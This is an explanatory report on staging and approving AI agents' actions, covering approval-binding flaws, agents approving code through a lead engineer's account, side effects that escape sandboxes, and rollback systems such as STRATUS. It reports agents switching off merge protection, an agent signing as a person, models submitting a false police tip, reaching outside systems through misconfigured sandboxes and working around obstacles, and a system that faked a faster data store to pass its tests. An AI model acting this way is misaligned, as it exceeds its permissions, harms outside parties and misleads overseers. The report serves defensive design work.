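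The most useful result is a bug that Arslan found in Janus, which would count a person's approval of a payment of 100 as approval of a payment of 1,000,000. Janus had tied the approval to the agent's current attempt at the step, and the agent could change the amount while approval was pending. Janus's own audit didn't detect this because each log entry was valid on its own. Arslan then tied approvals to the payment details, but later reviews found five ways around that fix, which a further update closed. So it isn't enough for an approval to refer to a request number, even in a carefully kept log.

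Janus itself holds back effects only for tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. Programs that use its Python toolkit must be written to respect its refusals. Its checks also rely on the amount the agent declares. In one test, a model read a loan application for €40,000 as a request for €4,000, and every check used the smaller figure. Nobody except Arslan has deployed Janus.

An outside review of Janus found another flaw, which let the agent answer a question reserved for a person by signing with its own key and claiming the person's role. Arslan has since fixed the flaw.

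### Who approved the changes at Bashi AI?

At Bashi AI, a London startup that makes credit-analysis software, agents routinely approved changes through a person's account. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined all 786 pull requests that the company merged into its product repository from 21 July to 16 October 2026. Manji was the technical lead whose account the agents mostly used, and also managed the only two other engineers, so the study describes one small firm from the point of view of the person most involved.

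Agents were involved in at least 657 of the pull requests, judging by explicit markers or by the account that opened them. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a business protects its customers' data, and wanted to show that a second person had approved every change. Its rule required a passing test run and an approval from an account other than the author's. But the agents had no accounts of their own, and Manji's account could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the settings that enforced the rule.

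Manji did not assume that GitHub had enforced the rule, and recomputed the result for each merge from the records. A merge passed if it met both of these conditions:

- Before the merge, an account other than the author's had approved the exact final version, and that approval was still in force.
- The latest required test run to start on that version before the merge had also finished before it, and had succeeded.

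| Period and destination | Merges | Merges that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September | 391 | 103 |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October | 59 | 41 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into the main branch | 263 | 263 |
| Enforced, from 3 October, into other branches | 10 | 4 |

The table leaves out 63 automatic updates to software packages. Most of the merges that failed during setup lacked a valid approval, at a time when administrators could still merge without one. During the transition, agents repeatedly turned off protection for individual merges, mostly under a recorded emergency procedure. Of the 18 merges that failed in that period, 14 were approved afterwards and four never were. A merge script also misread the test results and logged four merges as having passed when they had not.

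The six later failures were merges into working branches, which the protection did not cover. An agent merged a chain of pull requests into these branches in under a minute, before the tests on six of them had started. The tests later passed, and the combined change went through the full check before it reached the main branch. These cases suggest that an account an agent can use should not be able to turn off the approval requirement.

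The rule held for all 263 merges into the main branch. But for 71 of them (27%), an agent had submitted the only valid approval through Manji's account. In 57 of those 71, markers showed that an agent had also worked on the change, although GitHub's records show one person approving another's work.

Manji reports making some of the decisions in those 71 cases personally and having an agent pass them on, while leaving others to agents instructed to review critically. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell. The agents' part is known only because Manji's computer had kept transcripts of their sessions. There were no transcripts from the engineers' computers, so agents may also have helped review some of the other 192 merges. One engineer described using agents to read the changes and draft the reviews, then checking their findings and making the decision.

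This affects larger studies too. Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, analysed 29,585 pull requests involving AI coding tools and found that people made nearly all the merges, even with tools whose agents started at least 96% of the work. They acknowledge that the records show who carried out a merge but not who decided on it. They also identified agents by account type and name, so they would have counted an agent's merge through an account like Manji's as human. Their figure may overstate human control wherever agents use people's accounts.

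GitHub's records can also omit part of a decision that a person did make. One Bashi AI engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that someone first fix a related problem. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes were merged without the fix. The condition should have been a precondition that software could check, or the engineer should have requested changes instead of approving.

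Manji recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting only people's approvals, and recording each decision through a channel that agents can't use. Separate accounts matter more than any extra field in the approval record, because an agent logged in as the reviewer would pass the lecture's identity check. They also help when a company deliberately lets software approve changes. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count its reviewing agent's approvals towards the required number. Turning it on removes a human check, but the record still shows that an agent gave the approval.

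Even separate accounts would not show how carefully a person had read the changes. Three days after the study period ended, Bashi AI's agents were still using Manji's account, though Manji planned to give them their own before the audit.

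## Which side effects escape staging?

A valid approval covers only what is in the change set. Some effects reach real systems while the agent is still working, and rejecting the change set afterwards does not undo them. Most of these leaks come from ordinary work, such as running tests or looking something up, and they rarely involve an attack.

In the billing job, the leaks described here could get past the file branch, the database branch and the effect outbox.

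### Requests that leave during the run

A staging system usually lets reads through immediately because the agent needs real information, but some reads also change something. Taking a message from a queue removes it, and opening a one-time link uses it up. If the billing agent requests the next free invoice number from an accounting service, the service may reserve that number, and rejecting the change set then leaves a gap that an accountant has to explain. Opening a link in a customer's complaint to find out what it is about might close the complaint. By convention, viewing a web page should change nothing, but that depends on whoever built the page, much as the safety of a lookup during Terraform planning depends on the provider's code.

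Reads can also reveal information to the service that answers them. A web search for a customer's name and "insolvency" gives the search company a hint about that customer. Opening a web address sends any data in it to the site's owner, even if the page doesn't exist. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, explains that the chat version of Claude is exposed to this risk because it has access to private memories and can open web pages that contain hostile instructions. Anthropic therefore lets Claude's page-fetching tool open only exact addresses that the user entered or that its search tool returned. Willison was impressed by this design but reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in it. A diff would not show this kind of leak because none of the company's files or records change.

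Tests can make network calls that bypass staging. The agent runs the invoice tests with a single tool call, so a system that intercepts tool calls can only allow or refuse the whole run. If one test checks that customers get a receipt, the test program may connect directly to the email provider and send one. That email never goes through the outbox, because the agent did not use its email tool. A system that monitors network connections would detect the connection, but the traffic is normally encrypted, so blocking the provider altogether is easier than holding back one email.

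### What the copy shares with the original

Copying a project folder also copies any passwords stored in it. Docker's *Workspace trust*, a guide to the company's sandboxes for agents, states that agents have full access to the project folder and lists ".env" among the files they can change. Programmers often keep passwords and keys in that file.

Replacing the production database's address and password is therefore not enough, since a working key can turn up in any file, as the PocketOS token did. Someone has to search the whole copy and the environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to each program) for live credentials. They also have to search the database branch, which holds customers' real email addresses and perhaps tokens for charging their saved cards. If the billing software retries failed payments every hour, starting it on the branch could charge real cards.

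The copy may also share running services with production, such as a cache, which stores recent results so that software does not have to recalculate them. If the agent's test server uses the production cache, the new code may store its total for invoice 1042 there, and the live website will show the customer an amount that nobody has approved. If they share a queue, a test can add a payment reminder that a live program will send. The test server can also take a real customer's job from the queue and carry it out on the copy, so the work never happens in production.

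A side effect that escapes staging spreads further when it reaches a public package registry, where programmers download ready-made software. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a package published during one of Anthropic's security tests stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems.

Spending is easier to overlook because it does not look like a change. Rejecting the change set does not refund what the agent spent on cloud servers or paid lookups. The agent's tests can also count against usage limits shared with production. If a tax-rate service allows 10,000 lookups a day and the agent's tests use 9,500 of them, real invoices may fail that afternoon.

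Finally, rejecting a branch does not stop the programs it started. A background worker that retries failed emails every hour may still be in memory with a working password. Wang and Zheng explain that Linux can end a group of programs at once, but a program can avoid this by moving to another group. Control groups, another Linux feature, reliably end every program, but they need advance setup and usually administrator rights.

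### Where a copy of the files ends

BranchFS captures only changes to files inside its own folder. Wang and Zheng state that aborting a branch does not roll back network traffic, messages between programs or effects on devices. If the billing agent prints a test invoice, aborting the branch deletes the document, but the printed copy remains. If the agent's code hands an email to the computer's mail program, that program runs outside the branch and sends the email as usual.

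Even some file changes escape. A symbolic link is a small file that points to another location, and an absolute path is a location given from the top of the file system. Suppose the project's "templates" folder is a link to `/srv/shared/templates`, which the live billing software also uses:

1. The agent opens the apology template through the link, inside its branch.
2. The operating system follows the link to the absolute path, which lies outside BranchFS.
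3. The agent saves its edit, and the ordinary file system changes the real template.
4. BranchFS compares the branch with the original. The link itself has not changed, so the change set contains nothing about the template.

A simple precaution is to make everything outside the branch invisible or read-only to the agent's programs. Step 3 then fails with an error instead of changing the live template. But someone has to copy the templates into the branch before the agent can edit them.

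Wang and Zheng list other limits that make a branch behave differently from the original. A file can have two names, known as hard links, so an edit under one name appears under the other. BranchFS breaks that connection when it copies the file. It also can't store sockets, the special files programs use to communicate, so software that creates one in the project folder may fail in the branch but work in production. A branch can also run out of disk space, and any other software sharing the disk may then be unable to save its files.

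Wang and Zheng consider BranchFS sufficient for agent work despite these limits. That is reasonable for a self-contained code project, but the billing job depends on too many things outside its folder. As future work, Wang and Zheng propose combining file branches with a gateway that holds external actions until commit, similar to Cordon's outbox.

Some tools capture even less. Wang and Zheng note that Claude Code's own snapshots track individual files and miss changes made by shell commands, such as installing a package. Restoring a snapshot could therefore bring back the old invoice code but leave the new package in place.

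### Drafts and reviews that set off effects

Showing someone a draft often means putting it in a shared system, which can start other software. When the billing agent pushes its branch to the company's code repository, this may start continuous integration (CI), a service that automatically builds and tests new code. Docker warns that CI configuration files run on a push and that the agent can edit them. The CI service often holds deployment passwords that the sandbox lacked, so a script that was harmless in the sandbox may be able to change production after the push. Even an unedited configuration can have side effects, such as publishing a preview website for every branch. Drafts in other systems can también have effects before approval. For example, a draft invoice may immediately appear in the customer's online account.

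Until someone approves the agent's branch, a company can keep it in a private repository with no automation. The reviewer then loses the automatic test results, unless the company runs the tests in another sandbox without deployment passwords.

The reviewer can also cause a leak by opening the work. Docker lists several kinds of files that run code during normal development:

| File | What makes it run |
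|---|---|
| Git hook, a script attached to a Git action | Committing or pushing |
| Build file | Building the project or installing its packages |
| Editor task | Opening the project in a code editor |
| CI configuration | Pushing to the shared repository |

Under Docker's default setup, the agent's changes appear in the real project folder immediately. A reviewer who opens that folder in an editor to read the diff may therefore run the agent's code before reading it. The code runs on the reviewer's own computer, with the reviewer's passwords and no sandbox. This can cause harm even if the agent has no bad intentions. For example, the agent might add an editor task that recalculates invoices to check its work. The task was safe on the database branch, but it connects to production when it runs on the reviewer's laptop.

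Git hooks are the hardest to spot because they sit in Git's own folder and do not appear in Git's diff. Docker tells reviewers to check that folder separately. Putting the agent on a separate Git branch does not help, since the agent can still access the whole repository. Docker describes that option as a convenience and "not a security boundary".

Docker recommends treating the files like a pull request from an untrusted contributor and reviewing them before committing, building or opening the project. This is good advice, but it relies on every reviewer remembering to review first. A safer arrangement would show the diff on a web page that runs none of the project's code, include the `.git` folder in the list of changes, and give reviewers a disposable sandbox for trying the code.

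### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which test activity reached real websites. In different cases, Claude ran commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data or got around a limit on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

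The best-documented case happened on 18 July. Hutchinson (2026), in *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performing them. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the tip form, claiming to have seen someone matching a description near the scene. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

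The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The spam filter prevented further harm, but neither Anthropic nor the police had planned for that. Anthropic says that the cases it has found had minimal impact, and that it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House.

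In a separate case, the Associated Press reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) that a model submitted forms to a government website when it was supposed to prepare them and leave them unsent. Deferred commit depended on the model following this instruction, because no software blocked the submission.

An outbox could in principle have held both submissions. Building one is harder for a web browser than for an email tool, because the staging system has to distinguish a click that submits a form from one that opens a menu. Blocking every request that sends form data would also block many searches and logins. Some pages also save what a visitor types before the visitor clicks anything.

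Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension lasts until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary of the report (Park, 2026, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*). Anthropic is also changing its training, because in most of the cases a model worked around an obstacle when it should have stopped.

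Park explains that Anthropic used the live internet because a search for obscure information is hard to imitate offline, and because results can be compared with those of other models only if everyone runs the test the same way. The company also runs each task hundreds or thousands of times to measure average performance, so something a model does once in a thousand attempts is likely to happen, and on a live network it affects a real website.

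### Countermeasures and their costs

| Countermeasure | How it works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked network | The sandbox refuses all outside connections | The agent can't install packages or read online documentation |
| Allow-list | The sandbox permits only listed addresses | Someone has to maintain the list, and a listed service may accept changes as well as reads |
| Test credentials | The agent gets accounts that can't affect real customers | Every service needs a second account, which lacks the real records |
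| Recorded responses | The system replays answers that a service gave earlier | The answers age, and a new request has no recording |
| Mock service | A stand-in program accepts requests and returns plausible answers | Someone has to build it, and it behaves only as its builder expected |

Blocking the network prevents more kinds of leak than any other measure, if the block works. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the test environment connected to the open internet. Axios attributes this to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. A sandbox should therefore try to reach an outside address before every run and start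 only if the attempt fails.

Looking for leaks afterwards is slow. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of test runs and found three of the incidents. That search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, and the company didn't discover the fourth incident, from January, until August. It then scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. This search found no further cases of similar or worse severity.

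Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports another search, of recent tests of unreleased models. It found no case in which a model broke out of Anthropic's own sandbox, but several in which models made use of a misconfigured one. None of these compromised an outside system. Checking the sandbox's settings therefore seems at least as important as strengthening the sandbox. Anthropic also added a classifier that looks for escape attempts or unexpected internet access while the agent runs. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

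Allow-lists are more practical for coding agents, which need to download packages. But a single service often handles both reading and writing. A package registry provides downloads and accepts new packages, and a code-hosting site lets people read discussions and post replies. A company can point the agent to a read-only copy of the registry, or give it credentials that can't publish. The agent's requests can also reveal information to any service on the list.

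Test credentials suit services that keep test and live data separate, as many payment companies do. They work less well for finding the 40 wrong invoices, because a test account contains invented customers. The agent could instead have a read-only password for the real records, which prevents edits but doesn't protect any private information in them.

Recorded responses suit ordinary tests, which make the same requests each time. An agent chooses its requests as it goes, so it is more likely to make one that has no recording. The safe default is to return a missing-recording error. If the system forwards the request to the real service instead, the leak returns unnoticed. Recordings also need protection, since they may contain customers' details.

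None of these measures covers every leak. Spending needs a fixed limit, and background programs need control groups or a virtual machine that the system can shut down completely. Files that run when a reviewer opens them are a problem even if the agent had no network access, because the reviewer's computer has it.

### A tighter copy is less faithful

Cutting an agent off from the outside world also removes conditions it would face in production. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used to deliberately leave internet access on during its cybersecurity tests, which presumably made them more realistic, since real attackers have internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with its usual cybersecurity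 safeguards switched off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard practice.

These were security tests of a model without its normal safeguards, so they do not indicate how often a billing agent would cause a leak. But the companies and institutes that run such tests know more about isolation than most businesses do, and they still found it hard to contain a realistic test.

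For everyday work, a less isolated copy can give the reviewer better evidence. Suppose the agent sends its 40 emails to a mock email provider, which accepts them all. The real provider might refuse three of the addresses and limit the company to 30 emails a minute. The agent might have handled both problems if it had encountered them while working, but they now appear only at commit.

Combining real and mock services can introduce new errors. The agent might credit a customer through a mock payment service and then check the balance with the real one. The balance has not changed, so the agent may conclude that the credit failed and add a second credit to the change set. BranchFS avoids this problem for files because the agent reads back its own edits. A mock service must likewise store what the agent wrote and include it in later responses.

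The right level of isolation therefore differs between parts of the job. Finding the incorrect invoices requires real data, which the database branch provides without touching production. Tax rates change rarely, so last week's recorded answers are probably good enough. The emails should go to a mock provider, despite the loss of realism, because a mistake with the real one would reach customers. The change set should state which services were real, recorded or mock during the tests. Otherwise, a reviewer could take "40 emails accepted" as evidence about the real provider.

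## Which tasks can be staged, and which yield information only by acting?

The billing agent can finish its work on copies because no step depends on how anyone outside the company reacts. The 40th apology email would read the same whether or not the first customer had replied. But if the company also asks the agent to negotiate a lower price with its email provider, the agent's second message depends on the provider's answer to the first. The provider can't answer the first message while it is held in an outbox.

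### Five tests for a good fit

A company can check whether a type of job suits deferred commit by looking at records of similar jobs:

- **Reading is enough to do the work.** Did any step use the response to an earlier outward action? If not, the agent could have finished before anything took effect.
- **Software can write the effects down as changes.** Can it show each value before and after, or the exact message that would go out?
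- **The work can wait.** Would the longest likely review cost less than the mistakes it might catch?
- **The underlying state changes slowly.** How many change sets would fail a version check by the time someone approved them?
- **A reviewer can judge the result.** If someone plants known errors in a few change sets, do reviewers find them?

miclchen, in *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, describes a recruiting agent that would do fairly well on these tests. It drafts replies to eight candidates, pencils in three interviews, prepares updates to five candidate records and writes a Slack summary for the hiring manager. The agent can prepare all 17 actions without hearing back from anyone. miclchen's rough estimate is that a person could review the batch in three to five minutes.

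Whether software can stage such actions depends partly on the service. miclchen points out that Gmail has drafts and Google Calendar has tentative events. A customer database such as Salesforce may have no equivalent, in which case someone would have to build one.

A large change set relies on many records, so it can become outdated during review even if each record rarely changes. Suppose each of the 40 customer records independently has a 1% chance per hour of a change that affects its credit. After a one-hour review, the chance that at least one record has changed is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33%. After five hours it is 87%. The data may also be out of date when the agent first reads it, because copies of a database can lag behind the original, as Zheng and colleagues note.

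GoEx's designers argued that people judge results more easily than code. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) adds that people often discover their requirements by looking at a result. A company might not realise that it wants to require approval for large refunds until it sees the agent propose one. The reviewer still needs good evidence, though. In one of the paper's examples, an AI system made a data store six times faster, and the new version passed every correctness test. But it no longer stored the data and instead regenerated the test's predictable values on request. A reviewer who saw only the speed and the test results would probably have approved it.

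The table below applies the five tests to nine kinds of work. The ratings are rough judgements about typical cases.

| Task | Is reading enough? | Can software list the changes? | Can it wait? | Does the state change slowly? | Can a reviewer judge it? | What to stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually | Mostly | The whole job |
| Infrastructure | Mostly | Yes | Usually | Usually | Mostly | The whole plan, though its effect on live traffic appears only later |
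| Documents | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes | Yes | The whole job |
| Email | For notices, but not for conversations | Yes, as exact messages | Often | Usually | Yes | Each batch that needs no reply |
| Purchasing | Until a seller must confirm something | Yes, as an order | Until the quote expires | Not always | Yes | The comparison and the order |
| Incident response | For much of the diagnosis | Settings yes, recovery no | Rarely | No | Only after seeing the effect | The permanent repair |
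| Negotiation | Only for preparation | One message at a time | Usually | It changes with every reply | Mostly | Each offer, or limits on all offers |
| Trading | Only for research | Orders yes, prices no | Often not | No | Limits more easily than single orders | The limits |
| Laboratory work | Only for design | The procedure yes, the result no | Usually | Usually | The procedure yes | One experiment at a time |

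A company can often make reviews faster or diffs clearer, but neither provides information that comes only from acting. Negotiation and laboratory work can usually wait an afternoon for approval. They still don't suit a single commit at the end, because each step depends on the outcome of the previous one.

### What a copy cannot contain

An agent can use a copy only to learn about what is already in it. The database branch contains every invoice, but not the provider's response to an offer, because the provider hasn't decided yet. Similarly, a record of past share prices shows how the market moved without the agent's order, but not how much a large order would have moved the price. Researchers usually run laboratory experiments to find out something that nobody could look up.

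Live services are a less clear-cut case, since a good test environment can predict much of what they do. Krentsel and colleagues explain that some uncertainty always remains because every test relies on a model of the real environment, including its traffic, hardware and possible failures. No test within that model can show what the model leaves out, and a more detailed model will still leave something out.

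They make an exception for tightly limited problems. A circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers has 65,536 possible input pairs, so a test can cover them all if temperature and timing don't matter. A billing service with thousands of customers has no complete list of conditions to test.

### Fixed plans, adaptive policies and 81 endings

A fixed plan lists its actions in advance, while an adaptive policy chooses each action in light of what has happened so far:

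```
Fixed plan:       a₁, a₂, a₃, a₄
Adaptive policy:  aₜ = π(o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)
```

Here, a is an action, o is an observation and π is the rule for choosing the next action. The billing agent adapts as it works, but only to what it observes on copies, so it can present a fixed list of changes at the end. In a negotiation, the observations come from the other side and start only after the agent sends its first message.

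The agent could try to plan for every possible reply. *Optimal Limited Contingency Planning (2012)* studies such contingent plans, which branch like a tree according to what the agent observes. Suppose the email provider can respond to each offer by holding its price, lowering it or asking for a longer contract. After one round there are three possible histories, and each of those leads to three more:

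| Rounds | Possible endings | Messages to write in advance | Messages the agent will send |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 27 | 13 | 3 |
| 4 | 81 | 40 | 4 |

If a negotiation has n rounds and each message can receive r possible replies, an agent staging it in advance must write (rⁿ − 1)/(r − 1) messages to cover all rⁿ endings. With three possible replies and four rounds, a reviewer would have to read 40 messages, only four of which would be sent. Five possible replies and six rounds would produce 15,625 endings and require 3,906 messages.

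One way to control this growth is to limit the number of branch points, the problem the 2012 paper addresses. The agent could plan only for the provider's first reply and then return for another approval. It could also group replies, for example by treating every price below $9,000 the same way. Neither approach helps if the provider offers a discount in exchange for a public testimonial and the plan has no branch for that offer.

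### Why "queued" is not an answer

When an agent sends an email, Atomix returns a "queued" status, which is enough if the next step doesn't depend on a reply. But if the billing agent emails a customer to ask which of two bank accounts should receive a refund, it needs the reply to know which account to use. The agent can stop, guess, or prepare a refund to each account and hold both until the customer answers.

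Falsely telling the agent that a staged action succeeded would be worse. miclchen describes an agent that believes it has sent an email and writes a follow-up that refers to it. If the reviewer rejects the first email but doesn't notice that the follow-up depends on it, the recipient gets a follow-up to a message that never arrived. Telling the agent that the action is pending avoids the false belief, but the agent must then track which parts of its work are still hypothetical.

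*MemTX (2026)* blocks an irreversible call and explains why. In its example, the agent can't issue a refund while its conclusion that the customer is eligible is still provisional. The agent can settle that question and try again. This response is clearer than "queued", but it works only when the agent can settle the question itself. For the bank account, the system should send the question to a reviewer as a separate commit and pause any work that depends on the answer.

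### Simulated responses

A language model can play the customer or the email provider so that the agent can practise. To measure how realistic this is, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The study then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

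The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Most of the general-purpose models playing customers made the agent's job too easy because they tended to give all the relevant details at once and rarely complained when something went wrong. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, compared with 29.0% for people. The human participants were also playing a role, so customers with their own money at stake might behave differently from them.

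*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Success rates also varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. A company therefore can't correct for this by subtracting the same number of points from every result. Better instructions may not fix the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their findings, some of the simulator's behaviour became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

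Simulation is still useful for finding mistakes in the agent. A practice negotiation could show that the agent gives away the company's highest acceptable price in its first message. It can't show the provider's lowest acceptable price, because the simulator doesn't have that information. As with mock services, the change set should label any simulated answers, and nothing irreversible should depend on them.

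### Acting in small steps

The most direct remedy is to commit in stages. The agent prepares everything it can, a person approves the next outward action, and the agent continues once it has the real response. The four-round negotiation then needs four approvals, and the reviewer reads four messages instead of 40. This works well when replies take days, but if they take seconds, the reviewer has to stay at the screen and answer a series of permission prompts.

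A small pilot commits part of a batch to see how the rest will probably go. For new software, Krentsel and colleagues recommend starting with replays and simulation, then running a shadow deployment, in which the new version receives copies of live requests without affecting users. The company then releases the new version to a small group, then gradually to everyone, with automatic health checks and a tested way to roll back. A shadow deployment can show that the new invoice page crashes, but not whether customers understand it, because no customer sees it.

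Pilots detect common problems better than rare ones. If the email provider would reject all 40 apologies because of a formatting error, sending one would reveal the error. If it would reject only three of the addresses, a random pilot of five would include at least one of them 34% of the time. A pilot is also informative only if later cases resemble the first ones, so it is of little use in a negotiation with a single provider.

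Another option is to approve limits in advance. The company might let the agent offer up to $10,000 for a contract of no more than 12 months, and have a person review any other terms. The agent can then respond immediately, but nobody reviews its individual messages, so it could agree to $10,000 when the provider would have accepted $8,000. Limits also need to cover the total, since a trading agent limited to $100 per order can still lose a great deal over a thousand orders.

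A reversible probe is a small action that the agent takes to see what happens and then undoes. For example, the agent might restart one of ten servers or turn on the new invoice page for a single test account. Probes work poorly on people, because a provider that has seen an offer of $9,000 will remember it after the agent withdraws it. Gmail's 30-second "undo send" doesn't help, because it works by delaying the email, so the agent learns nothing about the recipient's response during that time.

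Requiring every action to be reversible can prevent an agent from doing its job. In *POLAR* (2026), Kang, Cho and colleagues tested software that, before an agent acts, looks for a way to undo the action. People write down how each tool's effects can be reversed, and the software scores the planned sequence of actions from 0 to 1 based on its least reversible step. It blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80.

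Blocking actions improved average task scores in only 8 of the 18 combinations of six models with airline, retail and telecom tasks. One weak model's score rose from 0.351 to 0.462 on airline tasks, while a stronger model's fell from 0.383 to 0.173 on retail tasks. The scores measure completed tasks, not prevented harm, so blocking may have had benefits that they don't show. But an agent that can take only reversible actions can't complete a task such as sending a payment.

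### STRATUS: act, measure and undo

When an online service fails, every minute of downtime may cost money, and restarting the service may be the only way to find out whether a restart will fix it. For cloud failures like this, the main alternative to staging is to make live changes and reverse the ones that don't help. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this without human approval.

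STRATUS uses four agents: one detects the failure, one diagnoses it, one tries to fix it and one undoes failed fixes. Only the last two can change the live system. An attempted fix is a transaction with four steps:

1. STRATUS records the current state of the system.
2. The fixing agent runs up to 20 commands. No other STRATUS agent can make changes in the meantime.
3. STRATUS measures how severe the failure is now.
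4. If it is no worse than before, the changes stay. Otherwise, the undo agent reverses them all. If the failure persists, STRATUS can try again, up to nine times.

The paper defines severity as a weighted count of problems:

```
μ(s) = w₁·|A| + w₂·|V| + w₃·|L|

Keep the changes if μ(after) ≤ μ(before)
```

A is the set of active alerts, V is the set of broken service promises, such as a maximum response time, and L is the set of unhealthy machines. The weights w determine how much each kind of problem counts. A complete outage has infinite severity, so STRATUS always tries to undo a fix that causes one.

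Measuring severity at the end allows a fix to make things worse temporarily. In one of the paper's examples, moving work off a faulty machine raises the severity from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9. Stopping at the first increase would have prevented this repair. In another example, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS reverses the changes and the severity returns to 15.

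Chen, Pan and colleagues call their guarantee "transactional no-regression". If the failure starts at severity 15, no transaction can end above 15, because STRATUS either keeps a state that is no worse or restores the previous one. The guarantee covers only the state at the end of each transaction. The paper describes the values in between as hidden, but only the other agents are shielded from them. If severity rises to 30 during a transaction, customers experience it. STRATUS also keeps changes that leave severity the same, so useless edits can accumulate.

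### How STRATUS performed

Chen, Pan and colleagues tested STRATUS on two benchmarks that create failures in simulated cloud systems. They also ran versions without undo and without retries. Every agent in this table used GPT-4o:

| Version | AIOpsLab, 13 problems | ITBench, 18 problems |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS with one attempt | 15.4% | 11.1% |
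| Best competing agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |

On AIOpsLab, STRATUS solved nine problems with undo and three without it. Failed fixes tended to leave the system in a worse state, which made the next attempt harder. STRATUS averaged 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with under four for the best competing agent.

Undo made no difference to STRATUS's success rate on ITBench. In eight of the problems, restarting the affected pods (small groups of running programs) cleared the alert because the faults the benchmark introduced did not survive a restart. STRATUS solved these by restarting pods one at a time, and Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that this may not work on real failures. Eight of its nine successes are therefore weak evidence of how well it repairs systems.

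*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, checks whether the system has actually recovered instead of relying on alerts. It tested STRATUS and two coding agents on 90 live problems. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, STRATUS fixed 78.5% of the failures, the highest rate of any agent, which the paper attributes to undo and retry. Claude Code fixed 75.6% with the same model.

The order reversed when the benchmark included brief, unrelated disturbances of the kind common in real systems, such as network delays. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code scored 76.3%. The agents often mistook a disturbance for the real failure. Disturbances could also distort STRATUS's severity score, causing it to undo a good fix because of an unrelated alert. The benchmark compared complete agents, so it doesn't show how much undo contributed to the scores.

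SREGym also provides good evidence that acting can produce information that reading did not. The agents ran about 19 to 28 read commands before first attempting a fix, but their diagnoses were still often wrong. Without the added disturbances, STRATUS repaired 61.5% of the failures it had misdiagnosed. It averaged 3.82 attempts on misdiagnosed failures, compared with 1.88 when its diagnosis was right. Clark and colleagues observed agents correcting a wrong diagnosis after seeing that the failure persisted.

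### When undo does not work

STRATUS's guarantee assumes that undo restores the earlier state exactly, which is fairly reasonable for Kubernetes settings. Before each change, STRATUS saves the affected object's settings on a stack, and the undo agent restores them in reverse order. STRATUS also blocks actions it recognises as impossible to undo and replaces some with safer ones, such as moving a file to backup storage instead of deleting it. Chen, Pan and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive commands, and that undo is harder for an application's own data and for effects on outside services.

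The severity score can also miss damage. Suppose a billing service stops working because it can't reach its table of tax rates, and an agent gets it running again by pointing it to last year's table. The errors stop, the alerts clear and the severity falls to zero, so STRATUS keeps the change. The service then sends invoices with the wrong tax, and restoring the old setting would not recall them.

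The lock that prevents conflicting changes applies only to STRATUS's own agents. During a real outage, human engineers are likely to be making changes too, so restoring a saved setting could erase their repairs. A version check before each undo would reduce this risk.

Most agent systems would need an undo mechanism added before they could adopt this approach. Ding and colleagues found undo mechanisms in only 27 of the 435 works they surveyed. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems (2026)* lists STRATUS's rollback among current practices for making agents reliable, but notes that the evidence for those practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

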